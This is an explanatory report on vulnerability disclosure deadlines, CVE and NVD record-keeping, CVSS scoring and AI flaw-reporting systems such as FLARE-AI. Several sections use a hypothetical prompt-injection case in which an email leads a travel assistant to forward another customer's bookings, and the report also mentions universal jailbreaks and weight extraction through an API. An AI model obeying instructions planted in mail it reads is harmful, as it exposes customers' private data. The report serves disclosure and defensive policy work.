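Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details of a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a more flexible rule for reports Anthropic makes from 1 January 2027.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
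| Normal deadline | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions to prevent large-scale harm: five in 12 years | 14 days for a maker that is making progress; more for unusually complex repairs |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with 7 more on request |
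| Full technical details | At the deadline | Generally 30 days after a patch |

Both rules cover flaws that these teams find and report to software makers. They don't commit Google or Anthropic to a date for flaws that outside researchers report to them. A researcher who found another attack like Comment and Control could choose when to publish it, but couldn't use this policy to hold Anthropic to 30 days.

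Anthropic's reasons are similar to Silvanovich's. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic now rejects the old norms' assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that others are unlikely to find the same flaw independently. It will also bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30 if a maintainer doesn't respond.

The two teams disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure date. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both severity and the chance of discovery. A maker with ten reports and time to fix five should start with the worst ones, and Anthropic's two deadlines at least encourage this. Project Zero needs the distinction less because it reports only fairly serious flaws.

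Project Zero's first step is also less strict than it looks. Under the old rule, if a maker fixed a flaw on day 10, details came out on day 40. Now they come out on day 90 unless the maker asks for earlier publication, so the details of any flaw fixed before day 60 stay secret longer. This is odd if secrecy after a patch is worth so little. The new rule's main advantage is that nobody has to agree on whether a flaw counts as fixed. Silvanovich says such negotiations are becoming unmanageable now that the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the 30-day rule of 2028, details will come out sooner than under the old rule in every case.

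Project Zero also announces, within about a week of a report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls. Willis says this should warn companies that build the product into their own, since they often take a long time to pass on a fix. For example, a company that sells an appliance containing an open-source inference server could prepare for the update. When the trial began in 2025, he expected the announcements to contain too little detail to help attackers. That may be less true now that an attacker can use a model to search any listed product for flaws.

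### Objections to shorter deadlines

A deadline protects users only if it changes how fast the maker works. Suppose a maker needs 50 days to fix a flaw, whatever the deadline. With a 90-day deadline, users can install the fix before the details come out. With a 30-day deadline, the details are public for 20 days before a fix exists. But if the shorter deadline makes the maker finish in 25 days, users wait half as long, and at r = 0.01 the chance that someone else finds the flaw before the fix drops from 39 to 22 per cent.

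Deadlines have made some software vendors faster. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took over six months. After Project Zero introduced deadlines, one vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent and another doubled the regularity of its updates. But these were commercial vendors with staff to reassign, which a volunteer doesn't have.

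The security researcher Marcus Hutchins voiced the critics' concern that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* supports his worry, reporting that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. If nobody can fix flaws at that rate, a shorter deadline mostly makes unfixed flaws public sooner. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by agreeing on a pace with each project and including a candidate patch where it can. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the company offers maintainers help from human security engineers. Such help probably matters more to a volunteer than whether the deadline is 30 or 60 days.

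Some flaws will become public before a fix exists. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws that were subject to its deadline. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in a 14-day grace period, leaving 60 that the team published unfixed. The new policy has no grace period. If makers had worked at the same speed without one, the team would have published about 15 per cent of these flaws before a fix, instead of 3 per cent.

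Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took skill and considerable effort. That position is hard to maintain while also arguing that AI models have made exploits quick to build. The better argument for publishing today is that attackers may already know about the flaw. How likely that is depends on how often others find the same flaw independently, which varies from flaw to flaw.

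A maker that rushes may also release a bad patch. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. An incomplete patch can be worse than none for a while, because it leaves the flaw open and shows attackers where to look. Fast updates can also cause outages.

Makers told Silvanovich that strict deadlines might lead them to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones reported by other people. The team had seen some makers do this under the old rule, and hoped they would go back to ranking flaws by impact once more researchers set deadlines. That seems optimistic for a maker with more reports than it can handle, because it will still fix the flaw with the nearest deadline first. Makers also feared that some companies would stop trying if they couldn't meet an immediate 30-day deadline, so Project Zero phased the deadlines in.

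Anthropic has already made exceptions to its own 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck, a vulnerability-research company, noted that ten findings had passed the deadline without being published. In November Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on critical and high-severity flaws that had reached the deadline. The extension was probably better for users than publication, but maintainers who expect one have less reason to hurry.

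### OpenAI's plan for the most serious flaws

OpenAI proposed a different approach in October 2026, after a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. A security company called Calif had found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and Wiz independently found both. The plan is for critical flaws that affect many products at once, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

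1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a workaround, for example, and a security company might write rules to block attacks.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included CISA and the White House's Super Intelligence Force.
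4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The plan doesn't set a fixed number of days for keeping a flaw secret. The responders reconsider the disclosure date if someone exploits or leaks the flaw, if a public patch reveals it, or if work on the fix stalls. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long the period should be.

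With early notice of a flaw, a cloud company that runs inference servers for thousands of customers could protect all of them before the flaw is made public. But every extra recipient can leak the secret. If each of 50 organisations has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent. OpenAI would choose recipients by their role in protecting others, how long they need to act and whether they can handle sensitive information, but the maintainers would make the final decision. Project Zero normally declines to share its reports with third parties. It has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

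Sharing with many organisations therefore makes most sense when they can do something useful before the patch exists. If they can only wait for the patch, the maker should probably tell as few of them as possible.

### Private reports that pass through hosted models

Overworked maintainers increasingly use language models to understand reports and write fixes, which creates another way for an undisclosed flaw to leak. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley asked the oss-security list what happens when a maintainer gives a hosted model a report that is still under embargo. Providers may train on users' prompts, and a later model might then help a stranger find the same flaw. He thought perhaps people shouldn't use models for embargoed patches at all.

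Dahlman replied that training a large model takes much longer than the list's 14-day limit, and that even 90 days is probably too short for this to be the main concern. He is probably right about training, but the Dragos study, published seven months later, suggests a faster way for reports to leak. An embargoed report sent through one of the breached hosting providers could have been among the prompts that thieves copied, although the study doesn't show that anyone searched them for vulnerability reports. A maintainer can avoid this risk by running a model on their own machine, but that model may be weaker.

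Stanley was also tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret. Tarreau wrote in the same thread that he increasingly treated such flaws as already known, and Coopersmith replied to Stanley that maintainers of the kernel and several DNS servers seemed to agree. Public reports let more people help with the repair and remove the risk that a tired maintainer will break an embargo by accident. ROI AI called the idea absurd because it would help attackers and put more pressure on maintainers. Dahlman also opposed it because publishing a report doesn't get the fix written and the interruptions would slow maintainers down.

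Defenders of embargoes have the better argument when a flaw was hard to find and users can't work around it. Secrecy helps much less when several people have reported the same flaw within days, or when users can protect themselves by switching something off.

### Flaws with no complete fix

All these deadlines assume that the maker can eventually repair the flaw. No maker can yet do that for prompt injection in general, so a deadline for fixing it makes little sense. The general technique also can't be kept secret, because it has been public for years.

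An ordinary disclosure deadline works for an attack on a particular product, because the repairs can be finished. To stop the researcher's attack on the travel assistant, the agency can limit what the assistant reads, and Flowyard's maker can change the default permissions. They can finish both repairs even though the model will still sometimes follow instructions in a stranger's email.

The case is harder if the maker only adds a filter that cuts the attack's success rate from 24 to 4 per cent. Under a rule like Anthropic's, where a patch can bring publication forward, somebody has to decide whether the filter counts as a patch. A fixed date like Project Zero's avoids that decision. Silvanovich expects more makers to protect users without a patch, for example by temporarily disabling part of a product, and plans to describe such protections without deciding whether the flaw is fixed. That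 approach would suit prompt injection well. On the disclosure date, the researcher could publish the attack's success rate before and after the change and say what customers should switch off.

When the same wording works on many companies' models, it is also hard to warn everyone affected before publication, as Anthropic aims to do for flaws that run through a whole ecosystem. CERT/CC showed in 2025 that it is possible to notify seven chatbot makers, but it is not possible to notify every company that has built an agent on their models. A short delay could still give the model makers time to train against the wording and the larger agent builders time to restrict permissions. A long delay would add little, because there is no final repair to wait for.

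Some makers will answer that their product is working as designed. Under its earlier rules, Project Zero published the details when a maker said it wouldn't fix a flaw, reasoning that people can discuss an ordinary bug in public. Publishing is fair to the maker, which can hardly deny that a flaw is a security problem and also ask for secrecy, but it may be hard on the maker's customers, who had no part in the decision. If Flowyard's maker gives that answer, the researcher should first make sure that the travel agency has blocked the assistant from other people's bookings. She would then have little reason to wait the full 90 days, or even 30, before warning Flowyard's other users.

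## Identifiers, records and severity scores

Before the researcher warns Flowyard's other users, the flaw needs a name that their software can search for. A CVE identifier provides one, but it is only useful if the right organisation assigns it and somebody adds the product's exact name, the affected versions, the type of weakness and roughly how severe it is. The US government tried to add these details to every record for about twenty years, but stopped trying in April 2026.

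### Who assigns the identifier

Every CNA has a published scope. A software maker's scope usually covers its own products, and a research company's usually covers flaws it finds in products that no other CNA covers. Under the CVE Program's 2025 rules, the CNA with the most suitable scope has a "right of first refusal". If Flowyard's maker is a CNA, the researcher asks the maker for an identifier. If the maker isn't a CNA but Flowyard's code is on GitHub, the maintainers can request an identifier from GitHub, which is a CNA for open-source projects. A "CNA of last resort", such as MITRE, handles products that no other CNA covers.

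If a flaw is already public and the first CNA refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that is still secret. If the maker refuses, the researcher has to go through the program's dispute procedure, so a refusal may give her a reason to publish early.

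AI products complicate this because they contain several companies' work. If Flowyard's maker traces a fault to an inference server that Flowyard is built on, it must tell the server's maker. If the server's maker is a CNA, Flowyard's maker must also let it assign the identifier. When two CNAs each have a claim to assign an identifier and can't agree, the lowest-ranking organisation that supervises both decides.

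The travel agency's assistant might not be covered by any of them. Flowyard's maker might blame the permissions the agency chose, and CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. It isn't clear whether an assistant counts as publicly available if customers can write to it but nobody outside the agency can install it.

Anyone can dispute a CNA's decision or the content of a record. The parties should first try to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, the record may be tagged "disputed", as Ray's is. A CNA can also reject a record it has published, for example if it decides that there was no vulnerability or that two records describe the same one.

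### One record, field by field

CVE-2025-3248 is an earlier flaw in Langflow than the one Sysdig's decoys recorded. It shows how much a CNA has to supply and how much is optional:

| Part of the record | What it contains | What the 2025 rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning CNA | VulnCheck, a research company | A CNA acting within its scope |
| Product | Langflow, versions before 1.3.0 | At least one product; fixed versions are only recommended |
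| Description | A stranger can send code to one address on the server, and the server runs it | A summary in English |
| References | Links to the fix and to the finders' account | At least one public page other than the record |
| Severity | 9.8 out of 10 | Not among the required contents |

The rules also require the vulnerability's type and recommend a CWE entry for it. VulnCheck describes this flaw as code injection, while CISA lists it in the KEV catalogue as missing authentication. Both labels fit, since the server runs a visitor's code without checking who the visitor is. But a company that counts its flaws by type would get different totals depending on which label it used.

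A CVE record must not be the first public account of a vulnerability, so a team that watches only new records will always learn of vulnerabilities at least slightly after they become public. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should publish the record within 24 hours of making the identifier public and must do so within 72 hours.

### What the NVD stopped doing

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Its analysts then "enrich" the record by labeling its references, choosing a CWE entry, calculating a severity score and writing an applicability statement, which is a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. The names in these statements follow the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) scheme, and NIST maintains the dictionary of names.

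The work depends almost entirely on one contractor. NIST let the contract lapse in February 2024 and didn't have a fully trained replacement team until November, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST had promised to clear the resulting backlog by the end of September 2024, but it grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The Inspector General's office considered one weekday a reasonable time to enrich a flaw newly added to the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to be using. NIST took longer for 34 per cent of the 226 the office checked.

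On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich every record in the NVD. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the three groups of flaws that NIST now prioritises: those in the KEV catalogue, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software", which includes operating systems, web browsers and security tools. All other records still appear in the NVD but get the lowest priority. NIST also moved unenriched records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" group.

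An agent builder such as Langflow doesn't obviously belong to the critical category. It might qualify because a federal agency uses it, or because attackers have already exploited it. If neither applies, NIST may not give its users a product name until somebody requests one by email, and it handles such requests only as resources allow.

NIST also stopped routinely calculating its own score when a CNA has supplied one. This is probably the smaller loss, because by August 2025 nearly 80 per cent of CVE Program participants included scores in their submissions, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, and CISA scored many of the rest under its own enrichment programme. NIST's officials worried that makers might score flaws in their own products too low, but gave the Inspector General no evidence that they did.

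Product names are harder to replace. Writing them takes up most of the analysts' time, which is partly why CISA stopped in December 2024, leaving NIST as the only government source. Even large software companies have struggled to submit names in the format NIST accepts.

There were far more records to handle under the new policy than planned. In May the Inspector General expected the 2026 total to pass 60,000, but it had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

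NIST hopes that automation will help it catch up. In August it asked the public 30 questions about modernising the database, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). One topic was whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment full of AI tools (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). NIST has also begun building a system of AI agents to help with enrichment, and scheduled a webinar presentation of it for 17 September (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026).

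Such a system warrants caution. In research that Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented in July, language models were better at detecting whether code was vulnerable than at choosing the exact CWE entry. They often chose the wrong entry from the right family of weaknesses. Okeke checked their answers against the NVD's labels, which may contain errors, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

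### What a scanner misses, and where else to look

Suppose a company runs Flowyard version 2.1 on a server. The scanner lists the installed software, converts each item to a CPE name and looks for NVD records with that name. If nobody has written an applicability statement for Flowyard's flaw, the search finds nothing. The company's dashboard then shows no vulnerabilities on the server, even though a public record describes the flaw accurately.

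A missing score causes a different problem. Many companies have a rule such as "install fixes for any flaw scored above 7 within two weeks". A flaw with no score doesn't trigger the rule, so an administrator has to notice it and decide what to do.

Tenable calls NIST's decision bad news for organisations whose scanning relies on CPE names, and says its own scanner doesn't depend on the NVD. This is a sales pitch, but the distinction is useful to buyers. A scanner that sends a harmless test request to a server can find Flowyard's flaw without a CPE name, once somebody has written the test.

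Databases built around software packages avoid part of the problem. GitHub's reviewed advisories identify a product by the name developers use to install it and list the range of affected versions. OSV, an open database that Google started, collects advisories from GitHub, the Python community and many other sources in one machine-readable format. Developers can use it to look up known flaws in a list of packages without converting names to CPE. OSV also accepts entries without a CVE identifier. Its entry for LiteLLM let users check for the two malicious versions by number.

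This approach works well for the parts of an AI platform that people download from a registry, but it doesn't work for a hosted assistant like Copilot, which has no package or version that a customer could look up. It may also miss software that a company installed from a ready-made container or copied into its own code.

The European Union's vulnerability database, which its cybersecurity agency ENISA opened in May 2025, has broader coverage. It assigns European identifiers, links them to CVE records and marks flaws that attackers are exploiting. It is a useful backup if the NVD is slow or unavailable. But it takes much of its content from CVE records, so when a CNA leaves out the affected versions, the European entry may lack them too.

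Flowyard's user would probably do best to check packages against OSV and keep a separate list of AI services and containers. Somebody has to read the notices that the makers of those services and containers publish.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

The companies that build the most capable models now find flaws in other people's software faster than CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can assign CVE identifiers to them, and many open-source projects have no CNA of their own. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a trial in which these companies may assign the identifiers themselves. After six months, the program will review the results and decide whether to continue, change, expand, extend or end the trial. The trial's published terms don't list any participants.

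A company in the pilot must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, choose a CWE entry and point to the product's repository or download page. It should include a fix where it can, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. The terms don't require the person who validates a finding to be independent of the company.

Before assigning an identifier, the AI company must also check who has the right to do so. If the product's maker is a CNA, the AI company may not assign one. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless the CNA's terms make this impossible. Otherwise, it must tell the maker that the maker can choose any CNA. If no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the identifier and publish the record.

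Three days is short for a volunteer who reads project mail only at weekends. The 72-hour limit is probably best read as deciding who assigns the flaw's CVE identifier, while the disclosure deadline determines when the public learns of the flaw. Under the same terms, companies must coordinate disclosure of medium- and high-severity flaws and should avoid exposing users to zero-days. Because the rule, read alone, might seem to let an AI company reveal an unfixed flaw after 72 hours, the CVE Program could prevent some arguments by stating this distinction explicitly.

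Another of the pilot's rules could do more harm. Under it, a company should not assign an identifier if strangers can reach the fault only in installations that the maker doesn't support or that matter little in practice. This would keep many theoretical flaws out of the catalogue, but it might also have kept out Ray's missing login. A Ray server open to the internet was arguably an unsupported installation, yet attackers found many of them. Under the general rules, an undecided CNA should assign an identifier, which seems safer for AI platforms because people often set them up in a hurry.

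### The forum of July 2026

The CVE Program held an online forum on AI-assisted discovery on 30 July, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. It later published notes on the talks and on a survey of the audience (CVE Program, 2026). Nearly half of those who described their work received and checked reports, so the survey gives a good picture of that job but a weaker one of other jobs.

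Their main complaint was the time they spend on useless reports. Some said they receive ten times as many reports as before. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a chip and software company, said outsiders report flaws that organisations found themselves months earlier. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described reports that cite files and functions that don't exist in the project. Ayala's team is building a tool, MINT, that checks whether those files and functions exist before a maintainer has to read the report.

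Several respondents said obviously bad reports are becoming rarer. Newer reports are well written and often include a demonstration, but may still be wrong, so maintainers can no longer rely on careless presentation to identify the bad ones. A few respondents thought quality had really improved, and they may be right too. If the share of good reports rises from a tenth to a fifth while the total grows tenfold, a maintainer has 20 times as many real flaws to fix and nearly nine times as many bad reports to reject.

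Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, said that one faulty library may be inside dozens of products under slightly different names. If the record identifies the library poorly, customers get false alarms that Red Hat's staff have to sort out by hand. Olandt favours the package URL, or PURL, a short standard address for a package. Flowyard's might be "pkg:pypi/flowyard@2.1". A maker can include these addresses in a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components), so that customers can search for them directly.

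The speakers disagreed about whether the growth of the catalogue is a crisis. In his talk "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE Program exists to name flaws, so more names mean that more organisations are finding and recording them, and only a small fraction ever need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence also said that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use. Daniel Larson of CISA was more concerned. He said that CNAs of last resort increasingly have to make decisions about abandoned projects on incomplete evidence, while the makers who could help are too busy to answer.

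Gamblin is right that a large catalogue isn't dangerous in itself, but it is a poor measure of the strain the survey describes, because duplicates and invented flaws never get a record. His colleague Ben Edwards noted that a finding becomes a CVE record only after people have reviewed it, so more discoveries don't lead directly to more records. A maintainer could therefore be overwhelmed in a year when the catalogue barely grew. Gamblin argues that choosing which flaws to fix matters more than counting them, and Empirical Security sells help with that choice.

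Chris Nims of the bank Capital One questioned how much effort should go into choosing which flaws to fix. His engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. The bank has AI write fixes, and people review them all and leave about 80 per cent unchanged. This policy suits a bank that controls its own code and releases it often, but a company that runs someone else's agent builder has to wait for the vendor's fixes and needs some way to decide which to install first.

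### How a severity score is built

Most companies start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 3.1, which is still common, bases the score on eight metrics. Four cover how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. Three cover how badly the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, covers whether the harm extends beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw.

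Each answer stands for a number. For Langflow's flaw, the attacker can be anywhere on the network (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), and it needs no privileges (0.85) and no action by a user (0.85). All three kinds of harm are high (0.56 each), and the scope is unchanged. The calculation is then:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915
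- Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- Score = 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

If the scope changes, CVSS uses a slightly different formula that usually gives a higher score. A flaw that doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero, even if it is easy to exploit. CVSS is therefore not useful for rating a jailbreak of a bare model, however dangerous the model's output.

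The severity score for a prompt injection attack depends heavily on who calculates it. Suppose two analysts score the attack on the travel assistant, in which an email makes the assistant forward another customer's bookings. They agree that the attacker can be anywhere, needs no special privileges because anyone can open an account, and doesn't need to trick a person. They also agree that the attack only reveals data, but they disagree about everything else.

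One analyst calls the attack simple because sending another email takes almost no effort. She says the scope changes because the flaw is in the assistant but the stolen data comes from the booking system. She also rates the loss of confidentiality as high, since bookings can contain passport numbers and show when a house will be empty.

The other analyst calls the attack complex because it works only 24 per cent of the time and the attacker can't control when it does. He treats the assistant and the bookings as one system. He rates the loss as low because each successful email exposes one customer.

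| Attack complexity | Scope | Loss of confidentiality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Changed | High | 8.6 (high) |
| High | Changed | High | 6.8 (medium) |
| Low | Unchanged | High | 7.5 (high) |
| Low | Changed | Low | 5.8 (medium) |
| High | Unchanged | Low | 3.7 (low) |

The first analyst's answers give a score of 8.6 and the second's give 3.7, so a rule to fix everything above 7 within two weeks would apply only under her score. Her view of complexity is more convincing, because an attacker who can easily repeat an attack doesn't need it to work every time. The other two disagreements are harder to settle without knowing how the agency built its system and what its bookings contain.

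Neither score would change after Flowyard's maker cut the success rate from 24 to 4 per cent, unless an analyst decided that the lower rate raised the attack's complexity from low to high. CVSS doesn't record success rates. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, is somewhat better, though it would still treat 24 and 4 per cent alike. It separately rates whether an attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control and may have to be repeated, and it replaces scope with separate ratings for the effects on the faulty system and on other systems.

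### Whether people agree on scores

Analysts also disagree about ordinary flaws. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had three of its cybersecurity specialists score a random sample with CVSS 3.1, so that two people independently assessed each flaw. All their answers matched for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12 per cent. Results from a test with an AI model were about as inconsistent.

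That figure makes the system look slightly worse than it is. Two analysts match only if they agree on all eight questions. If they agreed on each question 77 per cent of the time, and independently, they would match on about 12 per cent of flaws. Different answers can also lead to similar scores. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score, so they might do better than the Inspector General's staff. Treating a 7.1 as clearly more severe than a 6.9 would still be unwise.

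Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the July forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly when someone simply asks a language model for a score. He said models may do better if they answer each CVSS question using its written definition. A maintainer could then at least see which answer to challenge, as in the table for the travel assistant.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is a project to adapt severity scoring to AI agents. Version 0.5, an early draft from 2025, started with the CVSS score and used a second score out of 10 for features that can make an agent's mistakes more harmful. The analyst rated ten of these features 0, 0.5 or 1 each, including how freely the agent acts, which tools it can use, what it remembers and how unpredictable it is. The draft then averaged the two scores and adjusted the result for how likely an attack was.

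This captures something CVSS leaves out. A mail assistant would get a higher agent score than the CV scorer because it has more tools. It is less clear that analysts would agree more often. If both analysts gave the travel assistant 5 for its agent features, their scores before the final adjustment would be 6.8 and 4.35. The gap would be half as wide, but only because the formula averages in a number they share. They would still disagree about complexity, scope and confidentiality, and they could also disagree about ten more ratings. OWASP could check whether the new system is more consistent by repeating the Inspector General's test on AI flaws, with separate analysts scoring each flaw under both systems.

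## Reporting AI flaws and incidents outside the CVE system

A chatbot's dangerous medical advice may harm a patient even if nobody has broken the chatbot's security, so a CNA would probably find no vulnerability to number. A jailbreak that works on seven companies' chatbots doesn't belong to any one product. Sometimes investigators know that a theft happened but never find the fault that allowed it. People can report all of these problems to makers, coordinators or public databases, but these channels mostly developed separately and collect different information.

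Much can therefore go unrecorded. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Other writers use "universal" for a flaw that affects many companies' models. The same article says that a narrower alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

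### FLARE-AI and the forms it tries to connect

Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), developed these into three proposals. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise legal protection to people who test in good faith. A new shared system would send each report to every organisation that needs it.

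FLARE-AI, short for "Flaw Reporting for AI", is an open-source website where anyone can write a report about a general-purpose AI system and choose several recipients for it. Its developers released a demo on 1 July 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The second half of the CVE definition of a vulnerability is almost the same but covers only security policies. Under the wider definition, a jailbreak of a bare model clearly counts as a flaw, and so does a biased answer.

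The developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including these eight. They looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's disclosure form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
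| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE | Incidents in any AI system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD framework | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 7 | 29 | No |
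| FLARE-AI | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A longer reporting form doesn't necessarily cover more types of information. MITRE's form has 53 fields and covers 19 of the types that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while the OECD's covers 21 with 29 fields and FLARE-AI's covers 22.

Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but no separate fields for how the reporter accessed it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's product, such as Cursor. Makers told the developers they need these details to repair a flaw. The researcher with the travel assistant would have to supply them, since the same model might be harmless in an application that can't see anyone's bookings. Recipients also wanted to know whether a reporter had already published the flaw or was about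 to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question.

Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reports, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who did know had to copy the same information into many forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Researchers have to contact each organisation themselves because AI companies rarely seem to pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw.

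### What happens to a FLARE-AI report

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If the third answer is yes, the website refers the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts nothing further, because possessing or submitting such material can be a crime.

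The answers to the other two questions sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The researcher with the travel assistant took bookings only from her own second account, so she would answer "no" to the question about harm and "yes" to the one about bad intent. Her report would presumably be classed as a vulnerability.

She then sees only the fields relevant to her answers. After she selects the model, the website shows her the maker's policies so she can say which one the flaw might violate. She can attach evidence, give the steps to reproduce the attack and say when she plans to publish.

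At the end, the website produces a file with a standard label for each piece of information, so a recipient's software can read the model's name or the severity without anyone retyping it. The website suggests developers, coordinators and databases based on what she wrote, and she decides which of them should get the report. She can also download the file and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server.

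The design also allows the amount of detail to vary by recipient, so a maker would get the full technical report while an incident database would get only the public part. This matters for an unfixed flaw because some of the databases exist to publish what they receive.

People who report AI flaws also classify them, and they can get this wrong. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes someone who extracted part of a model's weights through OpenAI's API. It lists "testing" as how the flaw was discovered, but labels it as malicious use and as an incident that has already caused real-world harm. The extraction arguably did harm OpenAI, but a database that relied on these labels would count a researcher's experiment alongside real thefts, so someone still has to read the reports.

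### How the developers tested it, and its limits

Between June and August 2025, the developers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine from AI companies and Hugging Face, 14 academics, and staff from CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE and two bug-bounty platforms. They showed early versions to some of these people and asked security researchers to file reports on real flaws they had already found.

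Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act without writing back, so the form has a few required fields and many optional ones. Some people found the phrase "real-world" ambiguous, so the developers replaced it with wording about whether harm has already occurred. Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters its users might do little harm to each person but a lot across millions, so reporters now rate severity separately for individuals and for society. The developers also renamed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the old label seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

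This was useful work on the form's design, but the developers have not yet measured FLARE-AI's effect on the number of flaws reported or on how quickly recipients deal with the reports. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from the demo, although the paper describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens. For the rest, the website produced a list of suitable recipients and a file to download.

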